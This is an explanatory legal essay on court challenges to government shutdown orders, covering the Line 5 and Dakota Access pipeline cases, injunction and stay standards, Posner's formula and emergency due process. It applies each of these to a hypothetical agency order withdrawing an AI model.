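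Whether to abstain therefore depended on the main question in the case. If the dispute concerned state property law, as Michigan claimed, there was a good argument for leaving it to a state judge. Jonker thought it concerned federal law, so he decided it himself.

### Why Jonker blocked the notice

The Pipeline Safety Act gives the Secretary of Transportation power to set safety standards for pipelines. It provides that a state "may not adopt or continue in force safety standards for interstate pipeline facilities". This is express preemption, but Jonker still had to decide whether a notice ending an easement counted as a safety standard.

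Jonker held that federal law preempted Michigan's shutdown order. Whitmer and Eichinger might be right about the danger, he wrote, but "it was not their call to make". He based the ruling partly on what Michigan had ordered. Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation authority over the "operation" of pipelines, and an order to cease operation plainly regulates it. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which exercises the Secretary's powers, can itself close a pipeline that presents an imminent hazard. Courts had already stopped states and local governments from imposing much milder requirements, such as tests, emergency plans and minimum distances from buildings. Jonker reasoned that it would be odd if a state could not require a test but could shut the whole line.

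He also considered the easement's conditions to be safety standards. Whitmer and Eichinger had explained in the notice that the supports, coating and limits on bending protected the pipes from stress and corrosion. Michigan's lawyers conceded at oral argument that these conditions fit even the state's own narrow definition of a safety standard. The conditions were almost 40 years older than the 1992 act, but the words "continue in force" cover old standards too.

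The company's agreement to the conditions did not help Michigan either. Jonker relied on *Olympic Pipe Line v. Seattle* (2006), which concerned a pipeline that ran beneath Seattle's streets under an agreement with the city. After part of the line exploded and killed three people, the city demanded a pressure test. Olympic refused, and the city ordered it to stop operating the pipeline. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the city could not enforce the agreement's safety terms. Preemption protects the federal government's power, so a company cannot waive it by agreeing to a state's or city's terms. Vermont's laws had likewise been preempted despite Entergy's waiver.

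Michigan's public trust argument was harder to treat as imposing "safety standards", because the doctrine applies to any use of the lakebed. But the officials had relied on the risk of anchor strikes and oil spills, so Jonker viewed their decision as a judgment about pipeline safety. He treated the missing finding from 1953 the same way, since making that finding would require officials to consider whether the pipeline endangered the lakes. He also noted that the easement itself called the pipeline a benefit to the people of Michigan, though he did not decide whether that was enough under state law.

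His other reason for blocking the notice was the foreign affairs doctrine, which bars state action that conflicts with U.S. foreign policy. The leading case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose information about Holocaust-era policies, while President Clinton had reached agreements with European governments to encourage voluntary disclosure. The Supreme Court struck down the state law, although the agreements did not expressly preempt it.

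The foreign policy at issue in the Line 5 case came from a 1977 treaty in which the United States and Canada promised that no public authority would impede the flow of oil through pipelines between them. Canada invoked the treaty's dispute procedure in October 2021. It told Jonker that the treaty barred the shutdown and asked him to block it at least while the two governments negotiated.

The US government also supported Enbridge, but it asked the judge not to interpret the treaty. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice warned that a ruling on the treaty's meaning could strain relations with Canada or expose the United States to damages. Jonker agreed not to rule on the treaty's details, finding it enough that both governments opposed a forced shutdown. He said he could find no other case in which every affected country had stated so clearly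 that a state was interfering with its foreign policy.

This part of the ruling seems easier to challenge. The treaty allows some regulation by "appropriate government authorities". Jonker doubted that Michigan's order qualified but did not decide the point. If he misread the treaty, the shutdown might not conflict with any promise the United States made. He also relied heavily on the two governments' briefs, and a later administration could take a different position.

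The federal lawyers also disputed that the Straits were unprotected. They wrote that after the 2018 anchor strike, Congress required regulators to consider damage from anchors, and PHMSA tightened its rules for pipelines in the Great Lakes. But the ruling leaves the decision on whether to close Line 5 with a federal government that wants it open. If PHMSA judges the risk acceptable, Michigan can lobby Congress or the President, but it would still suffer nearly all the damage from a spill.

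### Michigan's case as a landowner

Michigan's best reply is that it was taking back its own land. The Pipeline Safety Act provides for federal standards on how companies build and run pipelines, but it does not give them the right to occupy someone else's property, so Enbridge's predecessor needed an easement. Michigan granted one in exchange for promises and kept the power to end it if the company broke them. Jonker's ruling lets Enbridge keep using the land but prevents Michigan from enforcing those promises.

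Michigan's lawyers call this "an endless, congressionally compelled occupation" in the state's opening brief on appeal, quoted by News From The States. Jonker had said at oral argument that it would deprive Michigan of "part of the bargain back in 1953", a remark the state cited to the Supreme Court in the immunity dispute (State of Michigan, 2026). A Great Lakes business group went further, telling Jonker that reading the act this way would unconstitutionally take the state's property.

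The claim that the easement was void from the start fits this argument especially well, because it concerns whether officials in 1953 had the power to give a private company rights over public lakebed without making a particular finding. The same question could arise over a marina or a telephone cable, and the answer does not depend on whether the pipes are sound. Several other states filed a brief supporting Michigan because they feared losing their own powers under the public trust doctrine. Flow Water Advocates' *Flow and Sierra Club file joint amici brief in Enbridge v. Whitmer* (2026) describes the doctrine as an essential part of state sovereignty.

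Michigan also argued that closing the pipeline was a decision about its route. The act does not let federal officials choose where pipelines go, and courts have generally read it as leaving that choice to the states. Jonker limited the states' power to new pipelines, because otherwise a state could close any existing one for safety reasons and call the decision a change of route. His ruling prevents this, but it also means that a state can choose a pipeline's route only before it is built. Michigan made its choice in 1953, when it knew much less about the risk to the lakes.

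The notice is the main weakness in Michigan's case. If the state was only a landowner ending an invalid grant, it did not need to discuss anchor strikes, corrosion and the consequences of a spill. But leaving them out might not have been enough. Jonker cited a 2025 appeals court decision that struck down two Iowa counties' minimum distances for pipelines because safety was their "primary motivation". Vermont had lost under a similar test. Judges would probably have asked why Michigan found a defect in the easement only after 67 years.

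Michigan also has to win on both issues on appeal, since the foreign affairs ground would block the notice even if the property argument succeeded. The state has argued that a private company cannot sue to enforce the treaty, according to CBS News. EarthRights' *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors of Foreign Relations Law* (2026) supports the state.

Whitmer appealed on January 5, 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Michigan Governor Appeals Loss Over Enbridge's Line 5 Regulation* (2026). Enbridge responded at the end of July, and the state filed its *Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026) on August 28. There was no sign of a decision by early December. Nessel's case can meanwhile proceed in state court, because Jonker's injunction covers only the 2020 notice and she is suing on other grounds. Enbridge can raise preemption there too, and a Michigan judge does not have to follow Jonker's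 view of federal law. If the two courts disagree, the appeals could easily take several more years.

In September 2026, Whitmer also urged Enbridge to stop using Line 5 rather than wait for a planned tunnel under the Straits, which could be a decade away, according to CBS News' *Whitmer urges Enbridge to shut down Line 5 within months*. By early December, Michigan had denied the company a permit it needed for its planned upgrade of the pipeline, Mattalian (2026) reported in *Line 5 Pipeline Permit Challenges Continue Across the Great Lakes*. States have more power over new construction than over pipelines already in use, but refusing an upgrade does not close the existing line and may even keep the old pipes in service longer.

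### Why the Bad River Band won its claim

Line 5 also runs under 12 miles of the Bad River Reservation in northern Wisconsin, home of the Bad River Band of the Lake Superior Tribe of Chippewa Indians. The Band sued Enbridge in 2019 and won because the company's right to use some of the land had expired.

The land is divided into parcels with different owners. According to Judge Michael Scudder's opinion in *Bad River Band v. Enbridge Energy Company* (2026), Enbridge may cross 13 of them until 2043, under an agreement for which it paid the Band $800,000 in 1992. It had only 20-year easements over another 15. Those expired on June 2, 2013, and required Enbridge to remove the pipeline within six months. By then the Band had bought shares in most of these parcels, and under federal law Enbridge could not renew the easements without its consent. The Band's council refused in 2017 and 2019.

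Enbridge argued that the 1992 agreement obliged the Band to consent, because both sides had promised to do whatever they reasonably could to achieve its aims. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, read that promise as covering only the 13 parcels in the agreement. A tribe gives up its power to exclude others from its land only if it says so unmistakably. Enbridge also relied on a rule that keeps a federal license in force while an agency considers a proper renewal application, but its application did not qualify because it lacked the Band's consent.

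The Band did not have to prove that Line 5 was dangerous, and its reasons for refusing consent, which clearly included safety, did not count against it. A 2010 accident, in which another Enbridge pipeline spilled more than a million gallons of oil into a tributary of Michigan's Kalamazoo River, influenced the Band's request for detailed safety information during the negotiations. Michigan revoked the pipeline's easement over similar fears, but Jonker treated that decision as safety regulation.

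Michigan cited an earlier ruling for the Band, but Jonker found it irrelevant because the Michigan easement had no expiration date. The cases also differed because the ban on safety standards applies to a "State authority", and the Band was relying on federal law, since Congress requires a tribe's consent to a pipeline on its land. Still, a state that wants to be able to remove a facility from its land would be wise to grant a fixed term, because it could then decline to renew without having to prove that the owner did anything wrong. Vermont's license for its nuclear plant also had a fixed term, but the plant did not stand on state land, so Vermont could not claim that a tenant had overstayed.

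The Band lost its public nuisance claim, which did depend on the pipeline's danger. At a bend in the Bad River, the current is wearing away the bank that covers the pipeline. After floods in spring 2023, the trial judge, William Conley, found that a rupture was imminent enough to make the pipeline a public nuisance, and he ordered Enbridge to follow a monitoring and shutdown plan. The Seventh Circuit canceled that order because Congress had put PHMSA in charge of such risks and given it the power to close a pipeline without a prior hearing. The claim rested on federal common law, which judges make only where Congress has not acted, so a statute displaces it more easily than it preempts state law.

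### A winning claim with no closing date

On June 16, 2023, Conley ordered Enbridge to stop using Line 5 on the disputed parcels within three years. Conley allowed the delay to give the company time to build a new section around the reservation. Both sides appealed, the Band because it wanted the pipeline gone sooner. The Seventh Circuit heard the case on February 8, 2024, and ruled almost 30 months later. At the hearing, one of the judges said a ruling would take at least a month, according to Courthouse News.

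In February 2026, with the appeal still undecided, Enbridge asked the district court to lift the June 16 deadline. The company said litigation over permits had delayed construction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The Band objected in *Enbridge Exploits U.S. Regulatory Gaps to Occupy Tribal Land* (2026) that Enbridge wanted to stay indefinitely in return for an unspecified rent. The court suspended the deadline, and the pipeline kept running after that date.

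On July 30, the Seventh Circuit agreed that Enbridge was trespassing and that the Band was entitled to an injunction. It found that the harm was irreparable and that the balance of hardships favored the Band, since the trespass was intentional and was on land the United States had promised the Band in an 1854 treaty.

The public interest was harder to judge, because closing Line 5 before the new section was ready would raise fuel costs and disrupt energy markets in the Upper Midwest and eastern Canada. It might also violate the 1977 treaty, because the court did not think an order to end a trespass was one of the regulations the treaty allows. But Canada accepted that an injunction giving Enbridge time to reroute would respect the treaty's goals, and the US government wanted the trespass to end. The court concluded that any injunction must give the company a reasonable opportunity to finish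 the new section. It found Conley's three-year deadline "too aggressive", and Conley himself had doubted that Enbridge could meet it.

This reasoning protects people who had no part in the trespass and would have paid more for propane. But it also helps an owner who was slow to prepare. Enbridge knew in 1992 that some of its rights would end in 2013, and Scudder wrote that the company had accepted the risk of losing them. Thirteen years after those rights expired, Enbridge got more time largely because it had no other route ready. AI companies and other owners whose customers cannot quickly switch could ask for time on similar grounds.

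Scudder wrote that Enbridge "must remove the pipeline", but the appeals court did not set a new deadline. It sent the case back to the district court to work out the terms, and suggested reporting requirements or financial penalties to keep Enbridge from delaying.

The restitution award may put more pressure on the company. A lawyer for the Band told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) that the company makes more than a million dollars in profit from each day of trespass. Conley had awarded the Band $5.15 million, less than half a percent of the $1.1 billion that Line 5 earned after tax over the period he considered. Most of the award was a share of those profits, based on how much of the pipeline's length crosses the disputed parcels (0.36 percent) and how much of the parcels the Band owns.

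The other $740,699 was for what Enbridge had gained by delaying payment for the new section. An expert for the Band had valued that gain at $296 million, but Conley reduced it by the same two factors. The Seventh Circuit held that he had probably counted some of the same gains twice and told the district court to calculate a new award. It also saw no good reason to reduce the gain from delay for the length of pipe on the parcels, since the whole gain came from the trespass. If the district court bases the new award on that gain and reduces it only for the Band's partial ownership, Enbridge could owe more than $200 million.

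## Whether an order stays in force while the case is heard

Enbridge could keep pumping oil through the Straits of Mackinac because Michigan never got a court to enforce its notice. A company facing an order that takes effect immediately is in a weaker position, because it must stop operating unless it can persuade a judge to suspend the order before the court decides whether the order is lawful.

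### The four questions a judge asks

Federal judges take their test for preliminary injunctions from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The case concerned the Navy's use of sonar to hunt for submarines during exercises off southern California. Environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental study first. A district judge let the exercises continue under six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two. One required ships to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The other required them to reduce its power in sea conditions that carry sound unusually far.

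The Court threw out both restrictions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

- they are likely to win the case;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favors them;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups had a strong case, and Roberts found that standard too lenient. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who is very likely to win can get an injunction with weaker proof of harm. Appeals courts still disagree about how far they may use the sliding scale.

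Courts ask much the same questions when someone requests a stay. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man facing deportation wanted to remain in the country while an appeals court heard his case. Blackman (2013) quotes the Court's factors, which include "a strong showing" that the applicant will probably win, irreparable injury without a stay, the harm a stay would do to others, and the public interest. A judge cannot assume that the hardships favor the applicant. When the government is the opposing party, judges treat its interest and the public interest as one.

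*Nken* also shows the risk of relying on what officials tell a court about harm. The justices reasoned that deportation is not always an irreparable harm, partly because the government had assured them that it helps deported people return if they later win their cases. In 2012 the Solicitor General's office told the Court that the return process had been less reliable than its brief implied.

An owner who challenges a federal agency's order can also seek a stay under section 705 of the APA, which lets the agency postpone its own action when "justice so requires" and lets a court postpone it to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. A stay suspends the order itself, and judges generally ask the same four questions before granting one. Congress can also forbid stays, as it did for imminent-danger orders in mines.

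Results are hard to predict even when the test is settled. Anthropic both won and lost interim rulings in its 2026 disputes with the federal government.

A challenger who wins a preliminary injunction may have to post security, a sum that compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires it from everyone except the federal government, but the judge sets the amount and often makes it nominal in suits against the government. An AI developer could easily post a bond for an agency's costs, but the bond would not compensate members of the public if the system then caused a disaster, because it covers only the parties. Section 705 does not require a bond, but it lets the court attach conditions to a stay. A judge could, for example, let a model run only for existing customers and under outside monitoring, which would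 protect the public better than a bond.

### When lost revenue is irreparable

Lost money is usually reparable because the losing side can repay it after trial. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, held in *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985) that an irreparable injury must be "both certain and great". A financial loss that the owner can recover later counts as irreparable only if it threatens the survival of the business.

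Income lost to a closure order often counts as irreparable harm because the owner cannot recover it from the government, as was the case for Entergy in Vermont. In 2021 the Supreme Court gave weight to the rent that landlords were losing under a federal ban on evictions, because they had no guarantee of recovering it. But some judges in Washington also require an unrecoverable loss to be serious for the particular company. Losing $200 million could put a startup out of business, while a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in a day and a half.

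The judge considers public danger when weighing the hardships and the public interest. In the sonar case, the appeals court had dismissed the Navy's fears about its training as "speculative" because the Navy had never worked under the restrictions. Roberts replied that the same is true of almost any defendant whose conduct an injunction would change. He faulted the lower courts for not deferring to senior officers' specific predictions, and he did not think the Navy had to wait for its training to suffer before objecting.

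A government defending an AI shutdown would cite this passage, but it might not get the same deference. The officers were making military judgments about a tool the Navy had used for decades. A civilian agency worried about a new model would have much less experience. Roberts also found it relevant that sonar training was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". That remark could help a government or a neighbor trying to stop something that is new.

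### Judge Posner's formula

In 1986, Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, reduced this balancing to a formula. He did it in a contract dispute, the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). American Hospital Supply was the only U.S. distributor of surgical stapling systems made by Hospital Products, under a contract that renewed itself each year, according to Quimbee's *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd*. The manufacturer ended the arrangement, and the distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction. Posner noted that the manufacturer was reorganizing in bankruptcy, so the distributor might never have collected damages. He upheld the injunction, and under his formula a judge should grant one if

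P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

The formula follows from the two mistakes a judge can make when ruling early. If the judge refuses the injunction and the plaintiff turns out to be right, the plaintiff has suffered Hp needlessly, so the expected harm from wrongly refusing is P × Hp. If the judge grants it and the defendant turns out to be right, which has a probability of 1 − P, the defendant has suffered Hd needlessly, so the expected harm from wrongly granting is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge should choose the ruling with the lower expected harm. A plaintiff with only a 25 percent chance of winning can therefore still get an injunction, but only if Hp is more than three times Hd.

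Posner meant the formula as an aid to thinking and did not expect judges to have exact numbers. Critics still objected, and the 1987 article *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called his attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice".

### A one-month AI shutdown in numbers

Suppose an agency orders a developer to withdraw an AI model, and a court needs one month to decide whether the order is lawful. The developer has a 30 percent chance of winning (P) and would lose $200 million that it could never recover (Hp). The left side of the formula is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million.

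The government says the model could cause $100 billion of harm. If the government shows a 1 percent chance of that happening during the month, Hd is $1 billion, the right side is $700 million (0.7 × $1 billion), and the order stands. If it can show only a 0.01 percent chance, Hd is $10 million, the right side is $7 million, and the judge suspends the order.

| Chance of a $100 billion harm during the month | Hd | (1 − P) × Hd | Result when P × Hp is $60 million |
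|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $700 million | Order stands |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $70 million | Order stands |
| 0.01% | $10 million | $7 million | Judge suspends the order |

The result changes when the probability of a catastrophe is about 0.086 percent, or roughly one in 1,200. The developer can prove its loss from its accounts, but the government has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate that probability. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the judge might have only a few days to choose between their estimates.

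The government also has to estimate the risk for the right period. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.008 percent a month. That is far below the 1 percent in the table, and the government would lose. The government should also count only the danger that the shutdown would remove. If thieves have already copied the model, or a rival offers an equally dangerous one, the shutdown removes less danger.

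A judge who accepted any damage estimate the government offered would almost never suspend a closure order. If the government claimed a possible loss of $10 trillion, it would win even if the chance of that loss were only one in 100,000. Judges who take the danger seriously therefore still have good reason to ask how officials arrived at an extreme figure.

The formula also handles harm to outsiders badly. It discounts Hd by the chance that the plaintiff is right, which makes sense when the defendant is a manufacturer that had no right to drop its distributor. But an agency that broke the law by skipping a hearing may still be correct about the danger. Suppose the developer's chance of winning is 90 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent. The left side is now $180 million and the right side is $100 million, so the judge suspends the order. The public still faces an expected loss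 of $1 billion during the month, because the agency's procedural mistake doesn't make the model any safer. A judge who weighed that danger separately, as part of the public interest, might well leave the order in force.

Most federal judges would not do this multiplication. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the developer is not "likely" to succeed, so under *Winter* it would normally be refused an injunction even if the risk of catastrophe were tiny. Some appeals courts are more flexible when a plaintiff raises serious legal questions and has far more to lose than the defendant. But whoever asks for an injunction must still show that irreparable harm is likely, and an improbable catastrophe may not qualify, however terrible.

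### The Dakota Access order that never stopped the oil

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil nearly 1,200 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River that gives the Standing Rock Sioux and other tribes their drinking water. The crossing is on federal land, so the owner needed an easement from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a project that may significantly affect the environment. The Corps concluded in July 2016 that this crossing did not need one.

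The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued within days. The tribes failed to get early injunctions, but the Army agreed to reconsider, and in January 2017 it announced that it would prepare an environmental impact statement. A new administration took office two days later and reversed course. The Corps granted the easement on February 8, and oil was flowing within months.

Later that year, Judge James Boasberg found gaps in the Corps' analysis but left the easement in place because he thought the Corps could probably fill them. By March 2020 he had concluded that it could not. Experts still disputed, among other things, whether the leak detectors would miss a leak of less than 1 percent of the flow, which could release up to 6,000 barrels a day.

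On July 6, 2020, Boasberg canceled the easement and ordered the owner to shut down and empty the pipeline by August 5. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), applied a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Under that test, a judge deciding whether to cancel an unlawful agency action considers how serious the agency's error was and how much disruption cancellation would cause.

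The owner said a shutdown could cost it $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021. Boasberg accepted that the North Dakota oil industry would suffer, but the Corps expected to finish its study in 13 months, and the owner had knowingly taken much of the financial risk. He also worried that if heavy spending could protect a project from cancellation, companies would build as fast as possible and then point to what they had spent.

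Boasberg contrasted the pipeline with a power line in Virginia. A judge had let that line keep its unlawful permit because hundreds of thousands of people might otherwise have lost reliable electricity. Boasberg saw no such threat to ordinary oil consumers. An AI developer could use the same distinction by pointing to hospitals or emergency services that depend on its model, since their losses would probably sway a judge more than the developer's own.

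The owner appealed and said it would need 86 to 101 days to empty the pipeline, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit takes Dakota Access off ice*. On July 14, eight days after the ruling, the appeals court granted an administrative stay, a short pause that gives judges time to read the parties' arguments. The court did not decide who was right in that order, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (D.C. Circuit, 2020). On August 5, the day of the deadline, the court refused to restore the easement but stayed the shutdown.

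The D.C. Circuit issued its full decision, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), on January 26. Judge David Tatel agreed that the Corps had broken the law and upheld the loss of the easement. But he reversed the order to shut down the pipeline, relying on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). In that case, the Department of Agriculture had let farmers plant alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller without first preparing an impact statement. A district judge canceled the decision and banned almost all further planting. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because plaintiffs who prove a NEPA violation must still pass the ordinary test for a permanent injunction, including proof of irreparable injury.

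Boasberg had treated the shutdown as a consequence of canceling the easement. Tatel thought that if judges were free to do this, they could avoid the *Monsanto* test entirely. He also distinguished an easement from a license. Canceling a construction permit stops construction, but a pipe without an easement is a trespass on federal land whether or not it carries oil. The owner did not need a federal permit to operate an oil pipeline, so the court had none to cancel. If Congress ever required a license to run a powerful AI model, canceling the license could stop the model without a separate injunction.

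The Corps now had to decide, as the landowner, what to do about the trespass. Tatel expected a prompt decision, but the Corps neither closed the pipeline nor gave it permission to stay. The tribes had already asked Boasberg for an injunction while the appeal was pending, and he now had to rule on it.

On May 21, 2021, in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the Dakota Access pipeline shut down. The tribes would be harmed only if the pipe leaked under Lake Oahe, the leak was large, the oil rose through 92 feet of sediment and clay, and the response failed. The tribes had not shown that any of these steps was likely. Federal data showed only one leak, of 1.7 barrels, in a decade from crude-oil pipelines installed with the same drilling method.

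The tribes then accepted that a large spill was improbable but asked the judge, much as Posner might have, to weigh its probability against its catastrophic consequences. Boasberg replied that the D.C. Circuit had made no exception for harms "of remote possibility but of great potential effect". He agreed that the severity of a harm can matter, and he did not require a spill to be more likely than not. But he thought the tribes had proved only a fairly small possibility of one, which was not enough.

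Four months earlier, Tatel had reasoned differently about the same spill. The Corps had argued that the risk was too low to require an impact statement. Tatel answered that an agency must consider both how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. Otherwise, he wrote, a vast category of projects would escape study, since the government does not knowingly approve pipelines or nuclear plants that are likely to fail catastrophically. The small chance of a disaster therefore justified studying the pipeline but not stopping it.

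The owner lost in both courts on the legality of its easement, but it never had to close the pipeline, and oil kept flowing throughout the case. Enbridge similarly kept Line 5 running across the Bad River Reservation after a court suspended the shutdown deadline.

These rulings are less discouraging for an agency that can issue a shutdown order itself. Boasberg pointed out that the tribes had to prove far more than the Corps would have needed to close the pipeline on its own authority. If an agency orders an AI model offline, the developer must seek the injunction and show that irreparable harm is likely. When the judge weighs the hardships, the agency can point to a remote but enormous danger, because *Winter* sets no minimum probability at that step. A 1 percent risk that would not win an injunction for a worried neighbor might therefore be enough to keep the agency's order in force. An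 agency that first had to ask a court for the shutdown could easily face the same burden as the tribes, unless its statute set a lower standard.

### What a model's customers can get from a court

A shutdown also affects companies and public services that use the model but may not be part of the developer's lawsuit. Until 2025, a federal judge who found a policy unlawful sometimes issued a universal injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing the policy against anyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), which arose from President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the authority to issue such injunctions. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue.

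This limit hardly matters to customers if the developer itself wins an injunction. The developer gets complete relief only if it can run the model and sell access to it, so its customers benefit without suing.

The limit matters if the developer accepts the shutdown and a customer sues alone. Suppose a hospital proves that losing the model would endanger patients. A judge could stop the government from enforcing the order against service to that hospital and leave every other customer cut off. This would be impractical with a pipeline, because nobody can keep 1,200 miles of pipe running for one refinery without serving others too. An AI developer can switch on a single account, which makes a narrow injunction easier to design, but limiting service to one customer might not make the model much safer if the danger lies in running it at all.

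The hospital might also win an injunction against the government and still get no service, because the injunction would allow the developer to serve the hospital but not require it to. Running a large model for one customer may cost more than the customer pays, and the developer might fear penalties if it misread the injunction.

Customers have several ways to seek wider relief. Sohoni (2026) lists class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent many others, and suits by associations and states. A hospital association, for example, could sue for its members. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* notes that *CASA* also left open whether courts may cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA. If a court canceled the shutdown order, or suspended it under section 705, no customer would need a separate injunction, but the developer would still have to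 choose to bring the model back.

*CASA* has not ended broad injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases in which judges had issued them against the second Trump administration before the ruling, and 14 of those injunctions were still in force a year later. Judges issued them in another 16 cases after the ruling. *CASA*'s limit would probably matter most if the government told a large group, such as all federal contractors, to stop using a model. A contractor that won its own case could use the model again, but its competitors might have to obey the order until they won relief too.

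## What the owner is owed: a hearing and sometimes compensation

An owner can challenge a closure order without disputing that the facility is dangerous, by arguing that officials should have heard the owner's side before they acted. This argument can succeed even when the President invokes national security, though the owner often wins only another chance to persuade the same officials. An owner can also seek compensation by claiming that the government took its property, but that claim rarely reopens the facility.

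### How much of a hearing comes first

Due process ordinarily requires officials to give an owner notice and a chance to respond before they deprive the owner of property. This requires only "some kind of hearing", not a trial, and the hearing can be as simple as an exchange of letters.

Courts decide how much more is necessary with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his medical reports. They had sent him their reasons and invited a written reply, but he argued that they owed him a full hearing first. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors, which Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes in full:

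- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because doctors' written reports usually settled such cases, so an in-person hearing would have prevented few mistakes. He could also collect back payments if he won later. The owner of a closed plant usually has no such remedy, so a mistake does more harm. The owner may also know something the inspectors do not, for example that a sensor was faulty or that workers had already replaced a cracked valve.

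### Acting first in an emergency

Officials may act first and hear the owner later when waiting would be dangerous. In October 1906, Chicago health officials went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food immediately. The company sued, arguing that the poultry was wholesome and that the ordinance gave the company no chance to dispute the inspectors' opinion. It also argued that the city had no need to hurry, since the poultry would keep for three months.

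In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court gave legislatures broad discretion to decide when a threat to health was too urgent for a prior hearing. A hearing might take a long time, and until it ended the city would have to trust the company not to sell the suspect food, or pay for a guard who might fail to prevent a sale. The owner could sue the officials afterward, and they would have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit to eat. Such a suit offers less protection today, because officials generally have immunity from damages for reasonable mistakes.

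When the company refused to hand over the poultry, the Chicago officials let nothing enter or leave the warehouse, which usually held about $2 million worth of food. The Court thought this looked "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but it did not rule on the point because the company's lawyer chose not to press it. A regulator who found one dangerous AI model would likewise need a separate reason to shut down the developer's other products.

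In 1977, Congress defined an emergency more precisely for surface mines. The law requires the Secretary of the Interior to immediately stop all or part of a mine's operations if an inspection finds a violation that endangers the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Virginia coal companies argued that this power violated due process. A trial judge agreed, partly because inspectors had issued three such orders against one company, which lost a lot of money before reviewers overturned them.

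The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). It first considered the standards that limited the inspectors. A danger to the public was imminent only if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the permit area before the operator could fix it. If the risk was death or serious injury, inspectors had to ask whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger until it was fixed. The Court found these standards more specific than others it had upheld, such as one that let officials intervene when someone was "unsafe or unfit" to manage a savings association.

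The Court also relied on prompt review. A mine operator could ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. If refused, the operator could go to court and could also get a full agency hearing. The trial judge had shortened the five days to 24 hours, but nobody had shown that five days was unreasonable or that an agency could meet the shorter deadline.

The justices treated the three overturned orders as evidence that review worked. A company that wins its appeal has still lost the production, but they held that a hearing "at some stage" is enough when only property is at stake. The coal companies had challenged the statute as a whole, so an operator who waited months for a decision could still bring a claim later. The justices also did not decide whether Congress may deny temporary relief altogether, as the Mine Act does for imminent-danger orders.

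### What national security does not excuse

In 2012, Ralls, an American corporation with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, halted construction and restricted access to the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

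The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided*, Ralls could still argue that the process leading to it was unconstitutional. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated due process. In a passage quoted by Ropes & Gray (2014), the court required the government to inform the company of the official action, provide the unclassified evidence behind it and let the company rebut that evidence.

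Ralls had already met CFIUS and given it information. The court found this "plainly not enough" because Ralls could not answer the government's concerns without knowing what they were (Squire Patton Boggs, 2014). An AI developer could make the same complaint if officials met with it several times about a model but never disclosed the test result that alarmed them.

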